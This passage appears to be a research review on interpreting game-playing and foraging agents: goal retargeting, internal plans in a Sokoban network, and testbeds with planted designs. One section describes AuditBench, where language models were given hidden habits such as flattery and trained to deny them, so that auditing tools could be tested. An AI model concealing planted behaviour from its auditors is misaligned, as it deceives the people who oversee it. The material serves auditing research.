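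The author repeated this for twelve tasks: hunting cows, snails, zombies or skeletons; making torches or arrows; gathering coal, iron, stone or wood; and placing stone on water or on lava. *Searching for Goals*, a version of the study on the author's site, describes placing stone on water as building bridges.

Transplanting 500 to 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the total) was enough for the original agent to match the retrained one on its task. In example episodes, transplanting 50,000 weights got the same agent to make torches, build bridges or hunt cows.

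Further checks suggest these weights are not arbitrary. When the author retrained the agent for the same task with five different random seeds, many of the same weights changed the most each time. Two random sets of 25,000 weights out of 5 million would share about 125, and five random sets would almost certainly share none. The weights for hunting zombies overlapped heavily with those for hunting skeletons, which requires similar skills. When the author transplanted the weights for two tasks at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

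### Why the author calls them reflexes

A small change in weights can redirect an agent that has no goals. Suppose an agent always takes the available action with the highest score. Mining coal in view scores 2 and attacking a cow in view scores 1, so when it sees both, it mines the coal. If training triples the score for attacking cows, the agent attacks the cow instead, though only the strength of one reflex has changed.

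The author thinks this kind of explanation is likely, and describes the agent as having partially retargetable reflexes but no long-horizon, goal-directed reasoning. Retraining the agent to gather coal might just strengthen its heuristics for gathering coal. The transplanted weights also seem tied to particular tasks. The author did not find a common set of "goal weights" that could direct the agent toward an arbitrary goal, and each transplant required an agent that had already trained on the new task.

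But the author calls the evidence from the weights inconclusive, because another explanation fits it too. The weights might evaluate each action by how well it serves various goals, and a transplant might increase the importance of one goal. The experiment with two tasks at once can't distinguish these explanations, because an agent could have either two strengthened reflexes or two goals whose values it adds together.

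The study leaves open how specific the transplants are. Every new reward scheme removed the rewards for the agent's other activities, so some of the shared weights may just suppress old habits. One could check this by giving the agent the weights for making arrows and seeing whether it also kills more cows. Few weights changed partly because of the penalty on changing them, but it is still informative that so small a change was enough.

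A better test would put the cow hunter in a cave with no cows. The agent should look for a way out if the transplant gave it a goal, but behave much as it did before if the transplant strengthened a reflex to cows in view. Torch-making is a less clear test. It requires the agent to bring wood and coal to a crafting table, but the original agent collects both in ordinary play, so a stronger tendency to craft torches when it has the materials could explain much of the gain.

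### The maze network of 2023

The Craftax study followed earlier work on a network that had two apparent goals. Langosco and colleagues had trained it to find cheese in random mazes, always placing the cheese in the 5×5 region at the top right. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) investigated what inside the network determined where it went. The network had 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image with small filters applied at every position. It saw the whole maze at every step and had no bodily needs to manage.

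The first test examined the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated. Always guessing that the agent would go to the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, and a regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the choice even after controlling for the number of steps. A planner would have little reason to use straight-line distance in a maze, because walls can make nearby cheese a long walk away. The agent seems more to be attracted by nearby cheese than to be planning a route.

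Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 channels, the location of high values tracked the cheese's location. The researchers replaced the activity of these channels with activity from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carried mainly the cheese's location, along with some other information.

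Next, the researchers set a single number in one channel to a high value, and the agent often walked to the matching part of the maze. They measured this effect by taking the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to the chosen square. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. If every move had these probabilities, the agent would follow a ten-step path without deviating about 1% and 3% of the time, respectively, though it could still arrive by a less direct route. Moving real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. Squares far from the path to the top-right corner were especially hard to target.

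Mini and colleagues describe these channels as a goal representation, but the channels may be closer to a representation of where the cheese is. Writing a false location into them resembles showing the agent false cheese, and an agent that walks there is still seeking cheese. The paper's results fit this reading. When the researchers subtracted the difference that cheese makes to the network's activity, the agent often behaved as though it could not see the cheese. Adding the same difference did not make it seek cheese more. A clearer change of goal would be to make the agent ignore cheese it can see and competently seek something else.

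*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarises a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, extended this work to an agent with several targets. The agent trained in mazes where it had to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to reach a gem. With all the locks removed, it could have gone straight to the gem, but it still went to the blue key first about 93% of the time. This suggests that the agent followed a learned order of targets rather than searching for the quickest way to the gem.

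Adding 4.8 to every number in one layer made the agent go to the green key first in 94% of trials. Activity in that layer normally rises as the agent collects keys, so the change may have made the network respond as if the blue key were already gone. The author warns that such a large change pushes the network outside its normal range. Setting activity to zero in chosen regions stays within that range, and it made the agent avoid those regions whichever object was there. The signal therefore seems to mark places worth visiting rather than a kind of object to pursue.

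### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, an agent can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable many moves before this becomes obvious. Guez and colleagues (2019) introduced DRC, a recurrent network that plays the game well. They gave it no explicit world model or search procedure. It usually has three layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board.

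*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that the agent often paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute, and that training encourages this. The pacing already suggested that the agent was planning, and the paper also found a representation of its plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead and affects what it does.

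Besides predicting the agent's own steps, the probes of Bush and colleagues predicted the direction, if any, in which it would push a box off each square. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best probe given the agent's internal activity at a single square scored 0.93, compared with 0.25 for a probe given the same square of the observation. With the surrounding squares included, the scores were 0.95 and 0.52.

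This gap is large partly because the baseline is limited to a few squares and can't relate a box to a distant target. The whole puzzle is also visible in Sokoban, so the observation always contains enough information to work out a solution. Timing gives more useful evidence of whether the network has worked it out. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, the plan that their probes read from it became steadily more accurate. During training, the agent began to benefit from waiting at about the time these plans appeared.

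They then built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along either a short or a long route. They added the probe direction for "never" along the short route and a direction pointing into the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent solved 90% to 99% of the walking levels and 56% to 81% of the pushing levels by the long route. With random directions of similar size, it did so in 28% to 34% of the walking levels and 4% to 32% of the pushing levels.

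Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a timed list of actions, such as "left in three moves, then up". Probes that predicted the action a fixed number of steps ahead did only slightly better than their baseline. The plan instead ties actions to places, as in "push right when the box is on this square". This matters for ForageWorld's planning claim because its probes also predicted the future at fixed numbers of steps, and such probes can miss most of an agent's plan.

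### The algorithm, step by step

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a DRC network builds its plan. They inspected its 96 channels and identified 59 "path channels". A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that the agent or a box will move right from there. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, their later presentation of the work, gives the network's size as 1.28 million parameters.

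1. **Start.** Filters that detect boxes, targets and the agent activate path channels on the squares next to them.
2. **Extend.** Other filters pass this activity from square to square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The filters that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn, so a path usually turns only when it can't go straight on.
3. **Stop.** Walls and targets contribute negative values, which keep the path from running through them.
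4. **Prune.** If a path reaches a dead end, the same filters carry the negative values back along it. The path weakens and an alternative can take over.
5. **Choose.** Where two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.
6. **Act.** The network copies the box's path into channels for the agent's own movement, extracts the next move and makes it. The new observation then erases that move from the plan.

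Two boxes may need to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network stores the later push in separate long-term channels and transfers it to a short-term channel once the earlier push is over.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by changing the network.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Erase what the 59 path channels carry over from earlier computation | Solved 57.6% fewer levels |
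| Do the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels | Solved 41.3% fewer |
| Do the same to the 37 other channels | Solved 10.5% fewer |
| Edit the box-movement channels to force a different move | Worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% using probe directions |
| Edit the agent-movement channels to force a different move | Worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% using probe directions |
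| Make negative values next to a failing path positive | Prevented pruning in 85.1% of long-term cases and 48.9% of short-term cases |
| Remove the connections between competing directions | Both routes stayed active |

Comparing equal numbers of path channels and other channels shows that the damage depends on which channels lose their content. The pruning test adds to the earlier evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, which came mainly from examples. The edits outperformed the probe directions because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. This makes the failed steering in Craftax less surprising.

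Taufeeque and colleagues also used this account to repair a failure. The network had trained on 10×10 boards, and on larger ones its plans faded before they connected. When the researchers strengthened the relevant weights by 20%, it solved zigzag levels up to 25×25, compared with 15×15 before. They found the same main structures in four more networks trained from different seeds. They can't yet explain when the agent switches between boxes, or why small, apparently irrelevant changes to a level sometimes alter its plan.

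### Does the planner have a goal?

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a term from Hubinger and colleagues (2019) for a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, which may differ from the one used in training. To test how the network chooses between plans, they gave it a box with two partly planned routes to a target. One route had 13 steps and the other had 7, and each had a gap of two squares left to fill. The network chose the longer route. When they widened the gap in the longer route to three squares, it chose the shorter one.

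So the network tends to take whichever plan connects first. It usually finds short routes because activity takes less time to spread along them. The training reward instead penalized the agent for every step. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but it shows that one can't infer a planner's standard for choosing plans from its reward.

The evidence that the agent has a plan is much stronger than the evidence that it has a goal a researcher could change. Its preference for plans that connect quickly comes from how activity spreads through the network, which doesn't seem to store that preference as a separate value. Bush and colleagues changed the agent's route to a target, but not what counted as a target. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes retargeting as infeasible in Sokoban because of the nature of the environment.

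### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that Sokoban demands more planning. In Craftax, the current view often shows what to do next, and an agent that wastes a few steps can usually recover. Bush and colleagues found some evidence that the task matters when they trained the same type of DRC agent on Mini PacMan. This game is closer to a survival task, since the agent eats food in a 13×13 maze while ghosts chase it and can kill it. Probes for the agent's path over the rest of the episode found little, but probes for the next 16 steps worked. The agent may plan only as far ahead as the ghosts' movements allow. These results are preliminary because Bush and colleagues did not report interventions in this game, and an agent's next 16 steps can be predictable without a plan.

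Architecture might matter too. A DRC network has a number for each square of the board in every channel, so it can easily extend a path from one square to the next. It can do this without repeated rounds of computation, since Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a version that ran only once per move. They even found preliminary signs in a feedforward network with 24 blocks of layers, where the probes' predictions of box movements improved until about the tenth block and their predictions of the agent's own movements improved until about the sixteenth. But all these networks preserve the layout of the board, whereas a transformer has no built-in map of it.

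The original training also put little pressure on the Craftax agent to develop a goal that could be changed, because the reward scheme stayed the same throughout. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same type of transformer in Craftax but supplies the current goal as an input. If probes and steering failed to find the goal even in that kind of agent, their failure in the original agent would be very weak evidence that it has no goal.

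The methods also differed, as the Sokoban researchers looked for plans square by square, while three of the four Craftax targets were kinds of event, such as the next item crafted. In Sokoban, probes for the timing of actions revealed little about a plan that other probes read easily, so the Craftax probes could have missed a plan too. Researchers could use more powerful decoders, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does to look for ten-step plans in a language model, but a powerful decoder may compute part of the plan itself.

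The Craftax results are therefore only weak evidence that the agent doesn't plan. The demands of the task seem the most likely reason for the difference, because the Mini PacMan experiment changed the task but kept the architecture. To separate the explanations properly, researchers could train a DRC network and a transformer on both Sokoban and a survival world, then apply the same tests to all four agents. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) turns the Sokoban findings into a checklist that could guide this comparison. The checklist includes predicting several steps ahead, refining plans gradually, revising bad routes, and extending plans from both ends. A forager might fail the last item and still plan, because it can't work backwards from food it hasn't found.

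The *Crusoe in Cogniland* project at Politecnico di Milano aims to train agents in a procedurally generated survival world and find internal structures that correspond to strategies such as taking risks or conserving energy. Small "constraint networks" would then steer the agent between strategies as it acts, without retraining it. The project's description gives no results yet. An agent steered towards conserving energy might simply move less, which could mean that the steering had only suppressed a reflex. Finding shorter routes on an unfamiliar map would mean that the agent was pursuing the new aim competently.

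## Testing the methods on agents whose design is known

Researchers who disagree about whether a trained forager plans can't look up the answer, because training produced the ForageWorld and Craftax agents and no one has a description of how they work. When researchers write or plant an agent's workings themselves, they can check whether an interpretation of the agent is correct, and so learn how far to trust the method that produced it.

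When an agent's design isn't known, researchers can check an interpretation against their knowledge of the task or against experts' explanations, but both checks are weaker than they look. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, the experimenters know the sorting rule that the agent has to infer, but they don't know how its network represents that rule. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examined an automated system that analyses circuits, the parts and connections of a network that produce a particular behaviour. The system often seemed to agree with human-written explanations, but this apparent agreement hid deeper problems with the evaluation. The human explanations may also be wrong, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that many published circuits fail strict tests.

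Known-design agents come from three sources, and their makers know different things about them.

| Source | What the makers know | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit program | Every variable and rule | Which parts matter most in a given world |
| A network compiled from a program, or trained to match one | Which component carries out which step | Whether other components also contribute |
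| A network with a planted reward, goal or habit | What they trained it to pursue or do | Where and how the network represents it |

### AffectWorld, a forager with open code

The AffectWorld agent, which Grimbly and colleagues described in August 2026, is an explicit program that has to manage hunger, thirst and suffocation in a 6×6 grid.

1. **Beliefs.** For each bodily need, the agent holds a probability for every level from 0 to 5, and updates these probabilities from noisy readings.
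2. **Precision budget.** A reading's precision, κ, is the chance that it is correct. The agent has four readings, one of which is a dummy that never changes, and their precisions can add up to at most 2.60. The agent gives 0.90 to the need it believes is most urgent and about 0.567 to each of the others.
3. **Planner.** The agent compares plans three steps long and favours those that it expects to keep its body near full.

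A wrong reading is equally likely to show any of the other five levels. Suppose the agent is unsure which of two levels a need is at, and the reading shows one of them. The odds in favour of that level are 0.90 to 0.02, or 45 to 1, if the agent is attending to that need, and only about 6.5 to 1 if it is not. If the agent divided the budget evenly, every reading would have a precision of 0.65 and the odds would always be about 9 to 1.

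Across 11 layouts, the attentive agent survived 0.414 of its trials, and an agent with an even allocation survived 0.199. A reversed control, which used the same uneven split but gave the highest precision to the least urgent need, did worse than the even agent, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.108 to 0.181. The benefit therefore came from attending to the right need, since unevenness alone did harm. The attentive agent's roughly twofold advantage over the even agent depends on the mix of layouts, because no agent survived the hardest ones and the even agent also failed on the medium ones. On five easy layouts, the attentive agent led by 29 percentage points.

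### What the code left open

The agent uses the precisions to update its beliefs, and the planner uses them to predict what the agent would sense under each plan. Grimbly and colleagues tested each use by giving one part of the program even precisions while the other kept the uneven ones.

| Version | Survival |
|---|---|
| Only the belief update uses the uneven precisions | 20 points below the full agent, which removes about half the benefit |
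| Only the planner uses them | 0.865 on five easy layouts, compared with 0.696 for the full agent; the difference was not significant |
| Only the belief update uses them, and the agent starts with rigid assumptions about what its readings mean | 0.023, compared with 0.905 for the full agent |

The planner's pathway seems to account for most of the benefit, and with rigid assumptions the agent can hardly survive without it. But κ also sets how accurate the readings are before either part of the program uses them, and the two ablations don't show how much of the benefit comes from better readings.

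Grimbly and colleagues studied attention and did not test any interpretability method, but their results are a useful warning for people who do. Although they had all the code, they needed experiments to learn which pathway produced the benefit. The size of each pathway's contribution changed with a single setting. Code shows which parts exist and how they connect, but their importance depends on the world and on what the agent has learned there.

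The code can also suggest an explanation that fails. The agents have to learn what their readings mean, and one would expect an agent with more precise hunger readings to learn them better. Grimbly and colleagues compared agents after the same number of observations:

| Agent | Average precision of hunger readings | Accuracy of what it learned about them |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.749 | 0.629 |
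| Even | 0.650 | 0.299 |
| Reversed | 0.586 | 0.524 |

The reversed agent had the least precise readings but learned much more than the even agent. Precision alone can't explain this difference, and the study doesn't establish what does.

An answer key also has to describe the program that ran. The main text of the paper gives the agent a policy precision γ of 16 and a planner that values informative readings. According to the supplement, the reported runs used a γ of 1 and switched off the separate reward for information. The agent chooses plan π with probability proportional to exp(−γG(π)), where a lower G is better. If two plans differ by 0.5 in G, the agent picks the better one about 3,000 times as often as the other when γ is 16, but only 1.6 times as often when γ is 1. Anyone marking from the main text would therefore mark as wrong a correct report that the agent often follows its second-best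 plan.

### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists have had similar worries about their own methods. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* is a parable in which specialists study computers as if they were brains. One of them collects a hundred machines damaged by hammer blows and works out that the video card is necessary for video.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard analyses of brain data to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I. They simulated all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction, decodes it, operates on numbers held in small stores called registers, and saves the result. Jonas and Kording asked whether the analyses would lead to that description.

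| Analysis | Result | Comparison with the real design |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each transistor in turn | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped every game, and the other 385 stopped only some games | Transistors carry out simple functions such as addition, and none is specific to a game |
| Relate each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors tracked brightness closely | The ones examined have no direct role in setting brightness |
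| Test whether past activity in one region helps to predict another's | Registers influence the accumulator, which holds results; in Pitfall, the accumulator does not influence the registers | The influence on the accumulator is real, but so is the one that the test missed |
| Summarise all activity with six components | Some components matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip computes |

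These analyses resemble the ones used on foragers. Someone who removed a network's units one at a time could easily find a set of "thirst neurons" that are no more specific to thirst than the 385 transistors are to Donkey Kong. The match with the clock resembles a successful probe that nobody has followed up with an intervention.

The study doesn't show that the methods must fail. Jonas and Kording tested the chip on only three games, and only while the games were starting up. They suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Experiments this narrow are easy to run in survival gridworlds, because a researcher can construct two situations that differ only in the agent's thirst. A trained network also differs from a chip, so a method might do better on one than on the other.

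*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposed artificial networks as a closer substitute for brains, since researchers can observe and change everything in them. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) then replaced brain recordings with activity from networks of known architecture, to test whether the usual comparisons between models and brains would identify the right architecture. Success varied a lot and depended on things unrelated to the architecture, such as which images the networks were given.

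### Networks built to match a program

A tool called Tracr compiles short programs into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know exactly what algorithm the network runs. But most of a Tracr network's weights are zero, and it stores each feature separately, which makes it very different from networks that learn from data. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by training new networks to carry out the same steps as the compiled ones.

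The training method is easiest to see in the corridor world with food at both ends. Suppose the program keeps one bit of memory, "heading left" or "heading right", and the researchers choose a group of units in the network to hold it. They take two runs in which the agent is at the same cell but heading in opposite directions. They copy the bit from one run into the other, in both the program and the network, and train the network until it turns round whenever the program does.

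This is not enough, because units outside the planned circuit might also affect the direction, and the training would never test them. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the activity of those units and penalised the network if its output changed. Without this step, units outside the circuit often influenced the output.

The benchmark has 86 networks. On the 16 used for evaluation, ACDC clearly outperformed subnetwork probing at finding the planted circuits. ACDC tests connections by intervening on them, while subnetwork probing learns which parts it can switch off. An earlier comparison, which relied mainly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, could not show which method was better, so testing on planted circuits can settle a question that hand-derived circuits leave open.

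Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, reran five methods on 16 planted circuits and tested two of their own. Several methods reached a median ROC-AUC of about 0.95 at ranking the circuit's connections above the others. But when the methods could select no more connections than the true circuit has, the best median precision (the share of selected connections that were in the circuit) was 0.708, and the best median recall (the share of the circuit's connections that were selected) was 0.586.

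Both results are possible because circuits are small. Suppose 15 of a network's 262 connections belong to the circuit. With a ROC-AUC of 0.95, a true connection still ranks below about 12 of the 247 false ones on average, so a list of the top 15 can contain many mistakes. The ranking of methods also changed when Tan and colleagues calculated the ROC-AUC over every possible threshold instead of ten fixed circuit sizes, with ACDC then having the highest median.

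The answer keys also have faults. When Gupta and colleagues set parts of their networks to zero, some parts outside the planted circuits affected the output. The circuits may not be entirely accurate, or zeroing may be an unreliable test. Tan and colleagues tried to add 30 networks to the benchmark, but only 8 passed their checks. Most of the others failed because they did not reproduce their programs' behaviour. The team also left out 48 of the existing networks because their circuits duplicated those of 8 others.

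### Planted goals and habits

A planted goal comes closer to what researchers want to find in a forager. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso described an attempt to build toy models with known rewards inside them and test whether probes could find those rewards. How the first models planned was very easy to find, and Garriga-Alonso came to consider them unrealistic. The project then turned to networks trained on Sokoban, which have no planted reward to check the probes' results against.

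The largest test of this kind uses language models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 habits, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to admit it. A language model acting as investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about the planted habit. Another model judged whether any guess was right.

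With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many different openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the target. Tools that read or changed internal activity did less well overall, and how much they helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the habit. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the target had learned from documents describing the habit and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference when it had learned from example conversations.

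A benchmark with only one way of planting habits could therefore have given the wrong impression of these tools. The comparison with chat is just as important, because if questioning a model reveals its habit, finding the habit with an internal tool doesn't show that the tool adds anything. A forager can't answer questions, but researchers can learn a lot by moving its food and blocking its routes.

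Sheshadri and colleagues found that every model showed its habit more strongly than the original model did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter standard to 13 AuditBench models before using them, requiring each to show its habit on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model. Only 7 passed, so if an investigator had found nothing in one of the other 6, the reason might have been that the habit was planted too weakly.

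### Are planted designs too tidy?

The main objection to all these tests is that planted designs may be easier to read than learned ones, and there is good evidence for this. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 language models that researchers had trained for a narrow purpose. Comparing a model's internal activity before and after that training revealed the purpose, even when the model was reading unrelated text. The paper concludes that the traces of narrow training are artificially strong compared with those of ordinary, more varied training.

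Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found a similar gap. They studied a common score for proposed circuits, which measures how well a circuit preserves the network's output when other signals are replaced. In pairs of circuits of the same size found by the same method, the circuit that reproduced the network's answers less well scored higher in 8.7% of pairs from planted networks and 18.0% of pairs from ordinary language models. The tasks and models also differed, so tidiness may not explain the whole gap, but error rates from planted networks could be too low for ordinary models.

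Gupta and colleagues reply that a method which can't find the circuit in a small, simple network can't be trusted on a large one. On this view, a planted design sets a minimum standard, so failure is strong evidence against a method, even though success is little evidence that it will work on harder cases. This argument is mostly convincing, but planting a design can make a network harder to analyse. Gupta and colleagues found that their training left very small gradients, which may have handicapped gradient-based methods. Those methods might do better on an ordinary network.

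Researchers can also reduce the difference between planted and learned designs. *Narrow Finetuning* recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible while making sure that the planted behaviour survives. Gupta and colleagues, whose networks each carry out a single algorithm, suggest putting many circuits in each network. However, nobody can measure the remaining difference without already knowing the learned designs.

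### A blind test for foragers

InterpBench and AuditBench use sequence tasks and language, so a test on foraging agents would need new agents. One team could build known designs into agents that live in a world with food, water and hidden obstacles, and another team could try to recover those designs.

1. **Choose the designs.** The planting team writes four programs that survive about equally well on ordinary maps: reflexes driven by the thirst gauge, a stored goal that lasts until the reserve is full, a remembered route, and a planner that looks three steps ahead.
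2. **Plant them.** For each of 12 recurrent networks, the team picks a program at random and trains the network to match it by swapping activity, as in InterpBench. It mixes in ordinary foraging so that the network also learns things that are not in the program. Some networks get a decoy, such as a record of the last meal that has no effect on movement.
3. **Check the plants.** The team confirms that each network behaves like its program on new maps and under new swaps, and replaces any that fail. It then seals the answer key, including the code that ran.
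4. **Recover the designs.** The second team gets the weights and the simulator, with a fixed limit on computing time. For each agent, it names the design, identifies the units that hold its main variables, and predicts the effects of several interventions that nobody has run yet.
5. **Measure what the internals add.** A third team gets the same agents and computing time, but can only change the world and watch what the agents do.

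Someone guessing among four designs would get about 3 of the 12 right, and 7 or more only about 1.4% of the time. A score of 7 would therefore be good evidence that the second team had learned something. But if the third team also scored 7, access to the internals would not have helped the second team name the designs.

The other answers need separate marks. A team might correctly name a stored goal but locate it in the decoy, and its predictions about interventions would then fail. The predictions also cover things the program's text doesn't settle, such as how much survival depends on the planner. For the simplest agents, the second team could submit a complete description. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers in the 1990s extracted finite automata, machines with a fixed list of states and transitions, from recurrent networks. A corridor agent with one bit of memory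 has only two memory states, so the planting team could check every transition.

The teams could repeat the test with more ordinary foraging in the training each time, rechecking the plants at every step. If the second team's score kept falling as the networks became less tidy, that would be reason to expect worse results on a forager that nobody had designed. If the score stayed about the same, the tidiness objection would be less worrying, at least for networks of that size.

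## Judging whether an interpretation is right

Even when nobody knows the correct interpretation of a trained foraging agent, a judge can test a proposed one in ways that a wrong interpretation would probably fail. A claim such as "the agent remembers where food is" is too vague to test this way, because a running average of rewards, a list of turns and a full map could all count as remembering.

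### Six steps and the mistakes they catch

| Step | Mistake it catches | How the mistake shows |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim so that it could fail | A claim too vague to be wrong | Nobody can name a result that would refute it |
| Write predictions before looking | An explanation fitted to the results afterwards | It accounts for every old result but predicts new ones no better than a guess |
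| Compare with simple rivals | Credit for something a simpler design would also do | A reflex or an observation baseline predicts the agent equally well |
| Test in unseen worlds | A pattern that belongs to the training maps | The interpretation's accuracy drops on new maps, though the agent still forages well |
| Intervene | Information that the agent stores but doesn't use | The agent behaves the same after a realistic swap |
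| Repeat over training seeds | An accident of one training run | Other agents of equal skill lack the mechanism |

To be falsifiable, a claim must specify what the agent stores, for how long, in what form, and how the agent uses it. The form is easy to leave out, but *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) discusses a result by Sutter and colleagues that shows why it matters. If an interpreter may match a network's activity to an algorithm's variables in any way, then under mild assumptions practically any network counts as carrying out the algorithm. Limiting the claim to what a linear probe can read rules out many of these matches.

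Writing predictions first matters because an analyst has many chances to get a positive result by luck. If an agent stores none of 20 candidate facts and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, at least one test will give a false alarm 64% of the time. The choice of analysis adds more chances. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven such choices in studies of circuits and concluded that the evidence doesn't hold up under changes that a reasonable analyst could have made. With only two options for each, seven choices would give 128 versions of one study. The written prediction should therefore specify the probe, the replacement values and the pass mark as well as the expected result.

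Comparing an interpretation with simpler explanations works best when combined with tests in unseen environments. Suppose a forager seems to return to its last food patch, but the patches in its training maps are mostly near the centre. An agent that simply heads for the centre would behave in much the same way. New maps from the same generator wouldn't distinguish the two designs, but maps with food only at the edges would.

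The usual check on an intervention, a comparison with randomly chosen units, can support a wrong explanation. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model choosing between two capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect, which was similar on new questions. But when Yavuz gave the neurons the values they had on other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. Their values were nearly the same for every question, so the model needed them for something general, and Yavuz found no sign that they stored anything about a particular city.

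Zeroing some of a forager's units might make it lose its way back to food, which would look like a loss of memory even if those units don't store the food's location. Swapping the units' activations between two lives with different food patches would test this. If the forager still returns to the patch from its own life, the units don't hold the patch's location.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a part's causal relevance from its causal role. If changing a part changes behaviour, that shows only that the part is relevant. To find its role, researchers need predictions that differ between rival accounts. One of the paper's examples comes from mice that have to wait before making a movement. Neurons on both sides of the motor cortex prepare for the movement, and each side might work alone or support the other. When experimenters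 briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Evidently, either side could maintain the plan for the movement and restore it in the other. The same pair of tests would suit a forager in which two groups of units both seem to hold the location of food.

Repeating the work over seeds means testing the same claim on each new agent, even if different units are involved. Hu and colleagues cite language-model studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent while the components carrying it out changed. Finding a mechanism in all five of five agents is reasonable evidence that it is common, because if it arose in only half of training runs, all five would have it about 3% of the time.

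### Faithfulness, completeness and simplicity

An interpretation can be good in one respect and poor in another, so it needs at least three separate marks.

- **Faithfulness** is whether the parts of the agent do what the interpretation says they do. One measure is the share of swaps after which the agent acts as the interpretation predicts.
- **Completeness** is how much of the behaviour the interpretation accounts for. One measure is the share of all moves that it predicts correctly.
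- **Simplicity** is how little one has to write down. One measure is the number of rules.

Papers use these terms differently. Sun and Toneva, for instance, call an interpretation "η-faithful" when its outputs are within η of the circuit's, which is closer to completeness as defined above.

Suppose a forager makes 1,000 moves. On 600 it walks to food it can see, on 300 it sees no food and walks to a patch whose location it has stored, and on 80 it is thirsty and walks to a lake. On the other 20 it can see food but is next to a wall, and no short rule describes what it does. A researcher replaces the stored location with a different one before each move and compares four interpretations.

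| Interpretation | Rules | Swaps that go as predicted | Moves accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no food in view and enough water, it heads for the stored patch | 1 | 300 of 300 | 300 of 1,000 |
| It always heads for the stored patch, which it updates whenever it sees food | 1 | 300 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| It heads for the lake when thirsty, otherwise for food in view, otherwise for the stored patch | 3 | 980 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 |
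| The same, with nine special cases for walls | 12 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

The first interpretation is entirely faithful but leaves out most of what the agent does. The second predicts three times as many moves with one rule, but it is mostly wrong about the cause, since the agent ignores its stored location whenever it can see food. The second might still be more useful for predicting where the agent will walk, but the first is a better guide for editing its memory. The third is much better overall and uses two more rules. The twelve-rule version looks perfect, but its nine extra rules explain only 20 moves and may fail on the next 1,000.

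Measures based on survival have a further trap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes scoring a group of parts by

necessity = 1 − (performance without the parts) / (normal performance), and

sufficiency = (performance with only those parts working normally) / (normal performance).

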